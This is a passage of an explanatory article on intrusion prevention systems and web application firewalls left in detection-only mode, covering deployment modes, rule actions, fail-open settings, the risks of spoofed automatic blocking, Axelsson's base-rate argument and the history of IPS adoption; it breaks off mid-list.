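# Intrusion prevention systems run in detection-only mode, and why operators hesitate to block

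## What these systems do, and what detection-only mode means

An intrusion prevention system (IPS) sits in the path of network traffic and can drop whatever it classifies as an attack. It grew out of the intrusion detection system (IDS), which watches a copy of traffic or activity and raises alarms. A web application firewall (WAF) sits in front of a website or programming interface, inspects incoming requests and can refuse them. Organizations buy IPSs and WAFs to stop attacks in transit. In blocking mode, these tools stop whatever matches their active rules. Most also have a detection-only mode, in which they only record or alert, often noting what they would have stopped. Many owners run their tools in this mode.

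Scarfone and Mell (2007) set out much of the standard vocabulary in *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They define an IPS as software that has all the capabilities of an IDS and can also try to stop incidents. They note that administrators can usually disable the prevention features, so that the IPS functions as an IDS. NIST drafted a revision of the guide in 2012 but retired it without finishing it, so the 2007 text still stands.

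### One malicious request

Suppose an online shop has a page that looks up products by number, and an attacker enters part of a database command instead of a number. If the shop's software passes that text straight to its database, the database may run the command and return customer records. This attack is called SQL injection. The request travels as packets. Each packet has a header, which contains the addresses and port numbers of the sender and receiver, and a payload, which contains the text of the request.

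The request first reaches the shop's network firewall. According to NIST's *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy*, a basic packet filter checks addresses, protocol, ports and direction, and ignores content. A stateful firewall also checks that each packet fits a connection it has already allowed. The attacker's request passes both checks because it is an ordinary connection to a port that the shop keeps open for everyone. Geier (2011), in *Intro to Next Generation Firewalls*, called this kind of filtering "all-or-nothing". The shop could block the attacker by closing its web port, but that would also block its customers. Newer firewalls read some application content, and many include an IPS, so the product categories overlap.

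An IPS reads the payload too. It reassembles the packets and compares the result with patterns of known attacks, typically across several dozen protocols. If it has a pattern for this injection, it can drop the request. But Scarfone and Mell point out that a network-based system cannot detect attacks inside encrypted traffic, so something has to decrypt the request before the IPS inspects it. The IPS may also guard thousands of machines running different software, and it cannot interpret every request exactly as the receiving machine will. Attackers exploit this by encoding characters in ways that the target decodes correctly and the IPS does not.

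The WAF sits directly in front of the web server and handles only web traffic. It usually decrypts the request itself or sits behind a device that does. It can then split the request into its parts and check just the product-number field, which should contain only digits. If a rule matches, the WAF can send the visitor an error page and keep the request from reaching the shop's software. Trustwave's *ModSecurity Reference Manual* (2011), written for a widely used open-source WAF, describes such tools as an outer layer to "detect and/or prevent attacks".

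Even a WAF's rules only roughly match what the application behind it should accept. A customer who reviews a database textbook may use the same words as an attacker. Many WAFs therefore add up scores from several rules before they act, and their owners still have to tune them.

### Watching a copy, or standing in the path

A passive, or out-of-band, sensor receives a copy of the traffic from a tap on the cable or from a spanning port, a socket on a network switch that repeats what passes through the switch. If the sensor crashes, the shop's customers notice nothing, but the original request goes through whatever the sensor finds. According to *IPS Concept*, a page from the manual of the popular open-source inspection engine Suricata, the engine inspects new data immediately when it runs as an IPS. When it runs as an IDS, it inspects data sent over TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic,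 only after the receiving machine has acknowledged it, so any attack in that data has already arrived.

Passive sensors can still interfere with traffic in some ways. They can send forged reset packets to both ends of a connection to try to make one end close it before the attack succeeds. Scarfone and Mell report that the resets often arrive too late and that the method works only on TCP. A passive sensor can also instruct a firewall to block an address.

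An inline device is one that traffic must pass through, so it can withhold packets, including ones it should have delivered. A faulty rule may turn away customers. An overloaded device may drop traffic or delay it until applications stop working, and a failed one may cut the connection altogether. A passive sensor in normal operation does none of this directly, which is why people associate outages with inline devices. However, installing a tap or reconfiguring a switch can interrupt service, and a passive sensor that controls a firewall can indirectly cause a wrong block (a false alarm that stops legitimate activity).

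Some products offer an arrangement in between. *Understanding Cisco Secure Firewall Deployment Modes*, a post by Blue_Bird on Cisco's user forum, describes one called "inline pair with tap". Traffic passes through the device, which copies each packet on arrival, forwards the original at once and inspects the copy. The device can therefore raise an alert about a packet but cannot block the original.

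### Rules, anomalies and errors

Most IPSs rely heavily on signatures, which are patterns that correspond to known threats. Suricata's *Rules Format* has a simple worked example. The rule matches when a computer inside the network sends a web request to a machine outside, the request uses the GET method, and the web address contains the word "rule". All of these conditions have to hold. A rule has three parts:

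- an action, which determines what happens on a match;
- a header, which gives the protocol, addresses, ports and direction;
- options, which describe the content to look for.

In the example the action is "alert", so a match produces a log entry and the request continues. If an administrator changes "alert" to "drop", Suricata logs the match and discards the packet. The rule still matches the same traffic, including traffic it matches by mistake.

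Signatures are good at catching known attacks but easy to evade. Scarfone and Mell's example is a signature for an e-mail attachment named "freepics.exe", which misses the same file renamed "freepics2.exe". Anomaly detection systems spend a training period of days or weeks building a profile of normal activity, such as the share of bandwidth that web traffic uses during working hours, and then flag significant departures from it. This can reveal attacks that nobody has seen before, but it can also flag a large monthly file transfer that did not occur during training. Analysts often struggle to work out why such an alert appeared. Many products also compare traffic with how a protocol should work. A 1,000-character username, for instance, is suspicious on any network.

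Whatever the method, each decision has one of four outcomes. Their consequences depend on the mode:

| Outcome | In detection-only mode | In blocking mode |
|---|---|---|
| True positive: an attack triggers a rule | The attack continues, and somebody may read the alert | The tool stops the attack |
| False positive: legitimate activity triggers a rule | An analyst loses time | The tool stops a customer or colleague (a wrong block) |
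| True negative: legitimate activity triggers nothing | The activity continues | The activity continues |
| False negative: an attack triggers nothing | The attack continues unnoticed | The attack continues unnoticed |

Only the first two rows differ between the columns. Switching to blocking stops the attacks that the rules catch, but it also blocks some legitimate activity. Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other, and Scarfone and Mell observed that many organizations accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer attacks. That is reasonable for a detector, because false alarms take up analysts' time. It is much less reasonable for a tool that blocks, and a rule set tuned for detection may need considerable pruning before anyone can safely enforce it. The balance also depends on the base rate, which is the share of inspected events that are attacks. Where attacks are rare,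 even an accurate rule can produce more false alarms than true ones.

### Where the mode is set

Whether an IPS blocks an attack depends on several switches at different levels, although people speak of "detection mode" as if there were only one. If any of these switches is off, the attack gets through.

Whether a system can block traffic depends first on its placement, because a passive or tapped device cannot drop anything, whatever its other settings. There is usually also a setting for a whole policy (a named collection of rules and options). Cisco's *Drop Behavior in an Inline Deployment* describes how an administrator can disable dropping on an inline device, which then generates intrusion events but lets the packets through. Each rule has its own action as well. Owners can apply different policies to different applications, exempt trusted addresses, or, in some products, enforce the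 rules on only a share of requests.

A device can be inline, with its IPS mode on, and still block very little. Suricata in IPS mode allows all traffic by default and stops only what matches a "drop" or "reject" rule, whereas a firewall normally refuses what no rule allows. In 2019 a user wrote to the Suricata mailing list that the general rule file leaves the engine acting as an IDS unless somebody changes the actions by hand. In *Suricata rules default action*, Herz (2019) replied for the foundation that makes the software and advised converting the chosen rules from "alert" to "drop". He cautioned that running as an IPS is "much more invasive" and takes more knowledge of the rules.

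Cisco has been moving away from the policy-wide switch in at least one part of its product. According to *About Network Analysis and Intrusion Policies*, Cisco intended Detection mode for testing inspections before letting them drop traffic. From version 7.4.0 of its management software, it has deprecated the mode for network analysis policies, which govern how the device decodes traffic and checks it for anomalies. Administrators can now set those drops rule by rule, and they cannot return a policy to Detection after moving it to Prevention. This is more precise, but it makes it harder to say simply whether a device is blocking.

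Settings at different levels can also conflict. One customer of Microsoft's Azure cloud asked whether its WAF, in Prevention mode, would block a request that matched a rule configured only to log. Dasari (2025), in *Does Azure App Gateway with WAF in prevention mode block the requests*, answered that it depends on the rule set, and that by default Prevention mode blocks matching requests regardless. Logs don't always show which mode is in effect. Cisco warns that if its separate file-blocking feature stops a packet that also triggers an intrusion rule, the event may be labeled "Dropped" even though the intrusion policy is in detection mode.

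Inconsistent names add to the confusion. Microsoft's WAF and the IPS in Zyxel's firewalls have "Detection" and "Prevention" modes. ModSecurity's setting is "DetectionOnly". Scarfone and Mell wrote of a "learning or simulation mode", and other products use "monitor", "log", "count", "simulate" or "audit". Some WAFs call it "transparent", but Cisco (2026) uses that word for a firewall inserted into a network without becoming a routing hop, whether or not it blocks. The "capture (IDS) mode" in Stonesoft's *Positioning IPS engines and Layer 2 Firewalls* refers to the engine's placement, where it receives replicated traffic. The clearest sign that a system is in detection-only mode is often in the event log, where Cisco uses labels such as "Would have dropped" and "Would block".

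### Failing open and failing closed

Someone has to decide in advance what happens to traffic when an inline device fails. A device that fails open lets traffic pass without inspection, which keeps the business running but leaves it unprotected. One that fails closed stops the traffic, which protects the business but interrupts its work.

Operators may have more than one such decision to make. Cisco's firewalls inspect traffic with a program called Snort, and Cisco's *Snort Fail Open vs. Hardware Bypass* distinguishes two options. The fail-open option covers a Snort process that is busy or down. Hardware bypass covers power cuts, hardware faults and certain software failures, and a failure that triggers fail-open does not trigger it. The fail-open setting matters during routine work as well as accidents. Cisco's *Snort restart traffic behavior* shows that when Snort restarts on an inline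 device, traffic passes uninspected if the fail-open option for a process that is down is enabled, and stops if it is disabled. Some packets may wait several seconds before the system recognizes that Snort is down.

In IPS mode, Suricata fails closed by default. It drops traffic when it reaches an error state or an internal resource limit, so that nobody can get around the rules by deliberately overloading it or causing an error. Attackers do flood sensors to exhaust their resources. Forcepoint's *Bypass traffic on overload* describes the other approach, in which an IPS under heavy load can inspect fewer connections, at the risk of letting some traffic through with no inspection or access control.

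An inline device in detection-only mode still carries the shop's traffic, so if it loses power and has no bypass, the shop goes offline. Turning off blocking prevents outages caused by wrongly blocked traffic, but not those caused by the device breaking down.

### Trials, choices and trials that nobody ended

The practice is puzzling because the owner has paid for a tool that blocks, put it in the path of live traffic, accepted the risk that it will fail there, and then configured it not to block. Complaints about this are nearly as old as the products. TaoSecurity's *Comment on Draft NIST Publications* (2006), a post on a security blog, noted that vendors had sold IPSs as a cure for false positives, although prevention was supposed to use the same inspection logic as detection. It added that many disappointed customers ended up running them in "detect only mode".

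Running in detection-only mode is sometimes an ordinary precaution. Scarfone and Mell recommend starting with a few sensors, with their prevention features disabled, because a new system is likely to produce many false positives until someone tunes it. Zyxel's *What is the difference between IPS Prevention Mode and Detection Mode?* reserves Detection Mode for initial deployment and testing and recommends Prevention Mode for production once the policies are tuned. Cassar, a co-founder of the security vendor Peakhour, reports that Microsoft suggests reviewing one to two weeks of traffic before returning its web application firewall to Prevention mode. He advises supervising that period because attacks still reach the application.

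Other owners never intend to block. O'Reilly's *Inspecting Traffic Without Blocking It*, a chapter from a book on Cisco firewalls, mentions organizations whose business continuity policy may demand passive detection. A factory that would lose more from a stopped production line than from any likely intrusion could sensibly choose passive detection, provided somebody reads the alerts. It is less clear why such an owner would want an inline device, since Scarfone and Mell generally advise placing sensors inline if they will use prevention and passively otherwise.

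Some tools stay in detection-only mode because nobody ended the trial. A team turns the mode on for two weeks, the log fills with matches that nobody has time to sort, and the engineer who planned the review moves to another job. Or the team does the review, finds one more false positive, and postpones blocking again. Nobody has decided against blocking, yet the configuration is identical to that of the factory that did. A survey that counts tools in detection-only mode will group both cases with tools installed last week, unless it also records how long each tool has been in that mode and who decided to leave it there.

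## 1998 to 2003: why early detectors were seldom allowed to act

The intrusion detectors of the late 1990s monitored only a copy of the traffic, but many could still respond to what they detected. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, reported that most commercial products had some countermeasure, such as closing connections or changing a router's filters. Owners could attach their own response programs to the rest.

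The evidence is anecdotal, but most of it suggests that few owners used these features. Los (2003), in *Active response... some thoughts*, a thread on a security mailing list, wrote that automatic resets were not widely popular at the large companies where he installed detectors. He would have avoided them on more than three-quarters of the networks he managed. When network operators discussed automatic address blocking in 2002, one asked, "Does anyone actually do this?!" Seastrom (2002), in *IDS shunning*, replied that an early product called NetRanger had done it successfully years before.

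Shimel (2003), a sales executive at the security supplier Latis Networks, wrote in the same thread as Los that he did not see the point of resets. His company had added them anyway because a competitor advertised them and some customers demanded them.

### Closing a connection and blocking an address

Passive sensors send forged resets, each of which ends a single connection. The sensor has to make each reset appear to come from the machine at the other end. It also has to give the reset a number that the receiving machine will accept, because the two machines on a TCP connection number the data they exchange.

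Attackers can modify their own machines to ignore resets, although a reset may still close the connection from the victim's side. The bigger problem is that a reset can arrive too late. In January 2003 the Slammer worm spread through a flaw in Microsoft's database server. The whole attack fitted into one 404-byte packet, according to *Active Response* (Syngress, 2004), a chapter from a book on the open-source detector Snort. By the time a passive sensor had seen that packet, the target had received it too. Slammer also used UDP, a protocol with no connection to reset. Kohlenberg (2003), who worked at Intel, made the same objection to resets two days after the outbreak began.

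Resets can also reveal where the sensor is. Every packet carries a counter that each router lowers by one, and Snort started the counter on its resets at 255. Abe Getchell, who started the thread that Los joined, described an attacker who receives a reset with the counter at 252 and normal replies from the server at 250. The attacker can infer that something three hops away sent the reset, and can count back to find the sensor's part of the network. Los worried more that an attacker could send a flood of packets that each provoked a reset, so that the detector would help saturate its owner's connection. Resets are now mostly an inline feature. Cisco's *Active Response Keywords* describes them as neither supported nor suited for passive deployments.

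The other common response, which operators called shunning, blocks an address. In a Cisco demonstration, one router sends another oversized pings and then a flood of pings. (A ping is a normally small message that asks a machine to reply.) A sensor detects the attack and reports it to a management console, and the router under attack receives a new list of traffic to refuse, which blocks further traffic from the attacker's address. Shunning is more powerful than a reset because it also stops later attacks from that address, including ones the sensor has no rule for.

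Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California did let its detector block traffic. The laboratory had run Bro, a monitor Vern Paxson developed there, since April 1996. In his paper *Bro* (1999), Paxson described how Bro made the border router drop all traffic from any address that was scanning the site, trying one machine or port after another to see what would answer. He found this "extremely useful" because it limited what attackers could learn. By the time Paxson (2000) spoke at a supercomputing conference in Dallas, the laboratory was cutting off about 40 scans a day among roughly 1.5 million daily connections. About half of the scanners were web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for search engines, and staff could add exceptions for them.

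### How a forged address turns a block against its owner

Bace and Mell (2001), in NIST's *Intrusion Detection Systems*, pointed out that a detector typically has to block the address an attacker appears to be coming from, because it cannot block a particular person. But the sender of a packet fills in the source address and can use somebody else's.

Ptacek and Newsham explained how an attacker could exploit this. Suppose that a company's detector shuns any address that sends it a flood of pings:

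1. The attacker picks an address that the company depends on, such as a name server, which translates the names of websites and mail systems into numerical addresses.
2. The attacker floods the company with pings that carry the name server's address as their source. Any replies go to the name server, but the attacker has no need of them.
3. The detector recognizes the flood, reads the source address and tells the firewall to block it.
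4. The firewall discards everything from the name server, including its answers to the company's own queries. Staff can no longer reach websites or send mail by name, although all the company's machines are working.
5. If the block expires after a time, the attacker sends another flood.

The attacker only has to send enough packets to trigger the rule, without breaking into anything. The same method would cut a company off from a business partner, or from many addresses at once. In Network Computing's example, an attacker forges a few thousand packets, covering every address that the internet provider AOL owned. A detector that shunned those addresses would lock out all of AOL's customers. Seastrom thought forged scans could make a detector shun the servers that hold the directory for top-level domains. Ptacek and Newsham added that a router can store only a limited number of filters, so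 an attacker could use them all up on harmless addresses, leaving none to block a real attacker.

Some attacks are much easier to forge than others. Ping floods, UDP packets and the opening packets of a TCP connection all work without a reply. But to complete a TCP connection, the attacker normally has to see the victim's answer, which goes to the forged address. A detector that waits for a completed connection is therefore harder to fool, though Ptacek and Newsham warned that attackers could target the way it checks. They concluded that some types of attack might never justify automatic countermeasures. Their examples of easily forged attacks included the ping flood, which Cisco used to demonstrate shunning.

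The damage also depends on how the detector responds. One that only sends resets can be fooled into closing legitimate connections, but it cannot easily cut off a whole site unless it closes a connection that everything else depends on, such as one that routers use to exchange routing information.

These writers described a possibility, and none reported a real case. In 2000, Paxson still expected attackers to start using forged traffic to cause denial of service. But the possibility was enough to put owners off. Syngress called the risk of self-imposed denial of service one of the main reasons many corporations hesitated to use active response. Outsiders could choose the evidence on which an automatic system acted, and the same problem arises with AI agents that read logs and messages an attacker can influence.

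As a precaution, the Berkeley laboratory kept lists of hosts and networks that Bro would never drop, and Cisco tells administrators to work out which addresses they can never block before configuring shunning. NetRanger's blocks expired after a set time. Wimer (2003), whose company Cylant sold an IPS that ran on individual machines, advised against dropping everything from an offending address. He preferred to drop only packets with the same address and port numbers, or those from the same TCP session. Knobbe (2003) objected to what he called the "all-or-nothing attitude" in the discussion and agreed with a suggestion to block only a few attacks that are hard to forge, such as web server attacks that need a completed connection.

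These are good defenses against forgery, but they take work to maintain. A never-block list is only as good as its owner's knowledge of whom the organization deals with. Network Computing also noted that dial-up providers often reassigned addresses, so a block might affect a customer who had been given an attacker's old address.

### Axelsson's base-rate argument

Ordinary traffic can also cause wrong blocks, without an attacker forging anything. In *Bro*, Paxson reported that legitimate traffic at his site often looked like an attack. Faulty software produced storms of 10,000 packets that did nothing except close a connection. Some machines sent different data when they repeated a packet, which an attacker can also do to hide text from a monitor. He warned against treating even "clearly" broken behavior as proof of an attack.

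Stefan Axelsson, then a researcher at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, calculated how rare false alarms have to be before most alarms are real. He set out the argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) and compared it with test results in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). Researchers in the late 1980s had hoped to build detectors that people could trust to respond unsupervised, but they recognized that this needed much more research, and Axelsson wrote in 1999 that it still did.

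He began with the medical example of a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000 and a test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because false positives among the many healthy people far outnumber the real cases. People tend to overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

Axelsson then imagined a small computer installation with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. Each day it produces 1,000,000 audit records, which are log entries of what users and programs do. Two intrusions occur a day, each affecting ten records, so the base rate is 20 in 1,000,000, or 2 in 100,000.

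Let I stand for an intrusion and A for an alarm, and let "not I" stand for harmless activity. P(A | I) is the detection rate, the probability that an intrusion sets off an alarm. P(A | not I) is the false-positive rate, the probability that harmless activity does. Bayes' formula combines them with the base rate, P(I), to give the probability that an alarm is real:

P(I | A) = [P(I) × P(A | I)] ÷ [P(I) × P(A | I) + P(not I) × P(A | not I)]

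Suppose that the detector catches 70% of intrusions and raises a false alarm on 1 harmless event in 1,000:

P(I | A) = (0.00002 × 0.7) ÷ (0.00002 × 0.7 + 0.99998 × 0.001) ≈ 0.014

Only about 1.4% of the alarms are real. If the false-positive rate falls to 1 in 100,000, the answer rises to about 58%:

P(I | A) = (0.00002 × 0.7) ÷ (0.00002 × 0.7 + 0.99998 × 0.00001) ≈ 0.58

Counting gives the same results. Axelsson treated each group of ten records as one "event", so the installation has 100,000 events a day, of which two are intrusions. A detector that catches 70% of the intrusions raises 1.4 real alarms a day on average.

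| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Real alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 100 | 1.4 | about 1.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 10 | 1.4 | about 12% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1 | 1.4 | about 58% |

Catching more intrusions hardly raises the share of alarms that are correct. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, even if a detector caught every intrusion, only about 2% of its alarms would be correct. Axelsson concluded that the limiting factor is how well a detector suppresses false alarms, and that in this setting the false-positive rate had to be below 1 in 100,000.

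He was writing about alarms that a person reads, but the same arithmetic applies to blocking. If the detector in the first row blocked every event that set it off, it would wrongly block about 100 events a day, or around four for each of the two dozen users. The detector in the last row would wrongly block one event a day across the whole installation. Many offices could tolerate that if the blocked event was not something as important as payroll.

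In 2000 Axelsson compared the target with the results of three published studies of real detectors. In one study, the anomaly detectors' false-alarm rates were at least ten times too high. Several systems missed the target by so much that only between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 of their alarms would have been real. The best signature-based detector in an evaluation for DARPA, the US military's research agency, came close to the target. But US export restrictions prevented Axelsson from examining the data, and he suspected that the test was too easy. The organizers had introduced new attacks between training and testing but had apparently left the harmless background traffic much the same, so the detectors faced few unfamiliar kinds of harmless behavior.

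### What the argument assumes, and where it weakens

The formula is undisputed, but its result depends on its inputs. Axelsson acknowledged that his were subjective, since almost nobody had measured how often intrusions occurred. NIST (2003) noted that a detector's false-positive rate is hard to measure because it may differ from one network to another.

A false-positive rate of "1 in 1,000" means little until somebody specifies what is being counted. If a detector judges whole sessions of 1,000 records instead of groups of ten, the installation has 1,000 sessions a day, two of which contain intrusions. A false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 then produces about one false alarm a day, and 58% of alarms are real, as in the last row of the table. The problem remains with the longer unit, because a session of 1,000 records gives a detector more opportunities to make a mistake. Axelsson recognized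 that he had "somewhat skirted" this issue by fixing the unit at ten records, and that different detectors and intrusions called for different units.

He also assumed that a security officer would stop trusting the alarms once about half of them were false, even if there were few enough to investigate. No one had tested this in computer security, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants. Automatic blocking doesn't depend on this assumption, because a firewall acts on an alarm no matter how many earlier ones were false. But users may lose patience when blocking interrupts their work, and the formula has no term for the harm that interruptions do to them or that missed attacks do to the owner.

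Axelsson's base-rate argument weakens where attacks make up a larger share of what the detector examines. An extreme case is the honey pot, a decoy machine that legitimate users have no reason to contact. Bace and Mell noted that any access to one is suspect, so the base rate there is close to 100%. The argument is also a poor guide to individual rules, since a few signatures can almost never match harmless traffic even when thousands perform terribly on average. Syngress considered Slammer ideal for an IPS because a device could identify the packet's purpose unambiguously. An owner who blocked only on rules this reliable could avoid most of the problem, but would stop only the attacks that those rules describe.

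### Gartner declares a market failure

On June 11, 2003, Gartner, a firm that advises companies on buying technology, publicly gave up on intrusion detection. Bekker (2003), in *Gartner: Intrusion Detection Systems a Bust*, quoted its analyst Richard Stiennon: "Intrusion detection systems are a market failure." Gartner predicted that they would be obsolete by 2005. It had four complaints:

- they produced false positives and false negatives;
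- they placed a greater monitoring burden on staff;
- they made responding to incidents taxing;
- they could not monitor traffic faster than 600 megabits per second.

Stiennon said that vendors were now hyping intrusion prevention systems and that these had "also stalled", and he did not recommend them as the solution. CRN's *Intrusion-Detection Systems Earn Failing Grades* reported that Gartner wanted companies to spend the money on firewalls that could inspect both network traffic and application content.

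The vendors replied the same day. Martin Roesch had written Snort and founded Sourcefire to sell products based on it. He told Fisher (2003), in *IDS: What Lies Ahead?*, that Gartner was advocating removing a layer of defense and was wrong to think detection could not improve. Tim McCormick of Internet Security Systems, which also sold detectors, rejected the claim that detectors had no value, but he agreed with Gartner that detection and firewalls were converging in the same products.

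Golomb (2003) wrote the most detailed reply, *Recent Gartner Report on IDS/IPS*. He worked on the Dragon detector at Enterasys but said he was writing for himself. He argued that companies bought detectors because attackers got past firewalls and other protections, and a detector was the last chance to find out. If it reported too many suspicious events, he said, the owner should tune it. He also pointed out that no IPS would block valid traffic that was dangerous only because somebody had misconfigured a server, which he believed was how most website defacements happened.

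Golomb also doubted vendors' claims. He described a test in which a leading vendor's fully updated product missed several publicly available attacks that were 3 to 24 months old, including one that exploited an Apache web server flaw that worms had also used. The test deserves some caution because Golomb worked for a competitor and did not name the product. Still, it concerned false negatives, which blocking does not fix and which drew less attention than the other half of Gartner's first complaint.

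Nearly all of Gartner's critics sold detectors. TaoSecurity Blog accused Gartner of having its own commercial motive, which was to sell expensive reports to frightened executives. In September 2003 the blog quoted a later article by Stiennon and two colleagues, in which Gartner's advice was milder. The article said companies should continue to detect intrusions but should not invest in stand-alone network detectors, because most enterprises would be detecting intrusions in their firewalls by 2006. The blog replied that detectors would also have improved by then.

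### Too unreliable to read, but reliable enough to block?

The dispute raised doubts about whether prevention could succeed where detection had failed. If a detector's alarms were too unreliable for an analyst to read, it was unclear why a machine should act on them.

Blocking helps with two of Gartner's four complaints. The device can act without anyone watching a screen, and there are fewer successful attacks to clean up. But blocking does not reduce false positives, and it makes the speed limit more serious because an inline device that falls behind holds up traffic. Gartner's preferred firewalls would face the same difficulty, since they too would have to identify malicious content. In September Gartner cited advances in algorithms and security processors, but faster hardware addresses the complaint about speed better than the one about accuracy.

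Golomb thought blocking was harder for a detector than monitoring. A passive detector can flag anything slightly odd and compare events over months. An inline device has to decide within fractions of a second and has "no room for misjudgment". Parveen Jain, an executive at Network Associates, which had bought both a network and a host IPS, accepted this. He told Sterlicchi (2004), in *IDS and Gartner: 12 months later*, that his company had to be more conservative because it could not tolerate the failure rate of traditional detectors.

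However, some alarms that are useless to an analyst are safe to block on. In an interview for eWeek's *Snort Author Stands by IDS* (2003), Roesch agreed that complaints about the quality and quantity of alarms were valid. But he said that many so-called false positives were real attacks on the wrong target, such as the Code Red worm, which exploited Microsoft's web server, attacking Linux machines. A device can drop these requests without harming customers. Roesch gave no figure for how many false positives were of this kind. The rest come from harmless traffic that resembles an attack, so they are unhelpful to analysts and unsafe to block on.

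Berkeley's experience suggests that even mistaken blocks can be tolerable. About half of the scans that Bro cut off came from web crawlers, which is roughly the error level at which Axelsson expected a human operator to give up on the alarms. The laboratory kept blocking anyway, as there were only about 20 crawlers a day, the harm to each was small, and staff could add an exception. It also helped that the system's developer worked there.

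A detector's alarms as a whole were not reliable enough to block on, but a carefully chosen subset might be. Andre Yee, head of the detector maker NFR Security, planned to include this kind of selective blocking in his company's first IPS. He told Sterlicchi that it would score each threat on a "trust index", drop traffic that matched well-known threats, and leave an analyst to decide about the rest. Customers would adjust the index over time. But this tuning would add work, and Gartner had objected to detectors partly because they already took so much of their owners' time.

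Many customers were not ready to try intrusion prevention. Roesch said in September 2003 that nobody was willing to risk the stability of their network on it, although he sold detectors and so had reason to think this. Vendors who wanted to sell prevention heard similar concerns. John Harrison of Symantec told Sterlicchi that technology chiefs at large banks wanted to be sure a block would not interrupt "a million dollar second of processing".

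### How the forecast turned out

Intrusion detection was not obsolete by 2005. Gartner itself kept ranking the vendors. *Snort is a "niche player"* (Yehudi, 2004), another mailing-list thread, mentioned Gartner's recent "Magic Quadrant" for intrusion detection systems, which covered the second half of 2003. Walder (2004), who replied in that thread, gave a talk called "IDS is Dead?" in which he compared the forecast with Gartner's earlier one that simple network terminals would replace all personal computers by 2001. In February 2007, NIST replaced Bace and Mell's guide with one by Scarfone and Mell that covered both detection and prevention (NIST, 2007).

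Gartner was more accurate about where the technology was going. Sixteen years after Stiennon's statement, its *Market Guide for Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (Lawson and Watts, 2019) still credited these products with the best detection in network security. But it also reported that firewalls were absorbing them at the perimeter, where an organization's network meets the internet. This move put inspection directly in the path of traffic and left each owner to decide how many rules should block.

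## 2004 to 2019: inline systems bought to block and only partly allowed to

*IPSes are Coming of Age* (Fisher, 2005) reported that the market for inline systems had grown steadily and attracted large suppliers such as Cisco and 3Com. When the first of these systems appeared, most vendors and analysts had expected them to remain a minor branch of the detector market, because administrators were so reluctant to run a device that could block traffic. According to Fisher, administrators no longer kept an IPS in "listen-only mode" for months. But Jason Anderson, a product manager at the vendor Lancope, told him that owners typically turned prevention on only for "a small subset of traffic where it can be highly accurate".

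Anderson's remark fits the following years better than Fisher's. In 2008, according to TahawulTech, Gartner analyst John Pescatore said clients could still take up to a year to become confident enough to put an IPS into inline blocking mode. Surveys from the period suggest that most owners let their devices block something, but few let them block everything they could.

### From a mirror port to a few blocking rules

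SC Media's *Traffic control*, an article from the mid-2000s, describes how most large organizations introduced an IPS. The usual steps were these:

1. Staff connect the IPS to a mirror port (another name for a spanning port) to watch a copy of the traffic.
2. They watch for a few weeks to establish a baseline of normal traffic and to learn which rules legitimate activity sets off.
3. They adjust the rules and move the device inline.
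4. They let it block a few kinds of traffic that they feel sure about, while the other rules only raise alerts.
5. They add more blocking rules as they come to trust the device.

Owners often began by blocking traffic that was unwelcome rather than dangerous. Frank Hayes of the vendor NitroSecurity told SC Media that many enterprises blocked peer-to-peer file sharing very early. Known viruses, spyware and many multimedia applications were also blocked early. Wrongly blocking file sharing does most companies little harm, so these rules were a low-risk way to find out whether the device worked. An owner at this stage could truthfully report using an IPS to block, even if every rule against break-ins still only raised alerts.

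Perry Jarvis, network operations manager for the city of Burbank, California, ran a Juniper IPS as a "sniffer" on a mirrored port for about a month, then wrote a set of rules and put the device inline. Burbank has 14 departments, each with its own applications. One of his later configuration changes cut the parks department off from its web application for tracking the city's trees. The application made database calls that were unusual for a website, and Jarvis admitted that he had no idea how it worked. He backed off, found out what had tripped the rule and restored the department's access. The month of monitoring could not have prevented this, because he made the mistake while adjusting a device that was already in service.

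Scarfone and Mell gave another reason for starting with only a few sensors. Many false positives recur on every sensor, so staff who correct them on the first few do not have to face them everywhere at once. Scarfone and Mell also suggested keeping at least one sensor just for testing updates, since even a short trial can show which new signatures are likely to cause problems.

### Where rollouts stalled

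Some organizations never got through the initial setup. Jeff Wilson, an analyst at the market research firm Infonetics, said in a press release from the IPS vendor TippingPoint (2008) that many deployments got "completely hung up" there. Buckley's *Intruding on the bottom line* reports that Donal Casey, a security consultant, went back to a client six months after installing its IPS and found that the client had unplugged it and put it in a storeroom. "They just couldn't cope with it," Casey said.

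Others got the device running but had not planned for the work that followed. VandenBrink (2013), in *Which IPS is "The Best"?*, advised organizations to set aside at least a few weeks to set up a simple IPS, and then four to eight days a month "forever", which is between a fifth and two-fifths of one person's working time. A more complex network might need a full-time person or a whole team. One reader replied that maintaining Cisco's IPS at a medium-sized service provider took at least one full-time employee, not counting alert analysis, and that most users the reader knew did not run it inline.

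VandenBrink complained that organizations too often installed an IPS as a "tick-box" for an audit and set aside no time for it afterwards. Buckley also found that many buyers were responding to auditors' requirements. If an auditor checks only that the company has an IPS, nobody has a deadline for finishing the rollout. But blocking did help in some audits. Dave Beesley of the consultancy Network Defence told Buckley that logs of blocked attacks were useful evidence under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on corporate accounting.

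The last step, adding more blocking rules, was hard to finish because vendors kept releasing new signatures for owners to review. In *Market Overview*, a guide for clients of the research firm Forrester, Kindervag (2011) told buyers to expect new signatures about once a week. Each one might match legitimate traffic. Infonetics found that customers applied between 40% and 74% of the updates they received, depending on the product. Richard Stiennon, a former Gartner analyst who had become independent, told TahawulTech that customers typically tried new filters in a lab first because some would "break the applications or block protocols". Sometimes customers never deployed them.

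Newer products still had to be managed and tuned. *Basic NGIPS Operations and Management for Intrusion Analysts* (Mahurin, 2017) sets out a framework to help analysts do this for "next-generation" systems.

### When a block is worth its cost

Whether an owner should let a rule block depends on how often the rule is right and how much each kind of mistake costs. A simple version of the decision needs four quantities:

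- p, the chance that an alarm is real;
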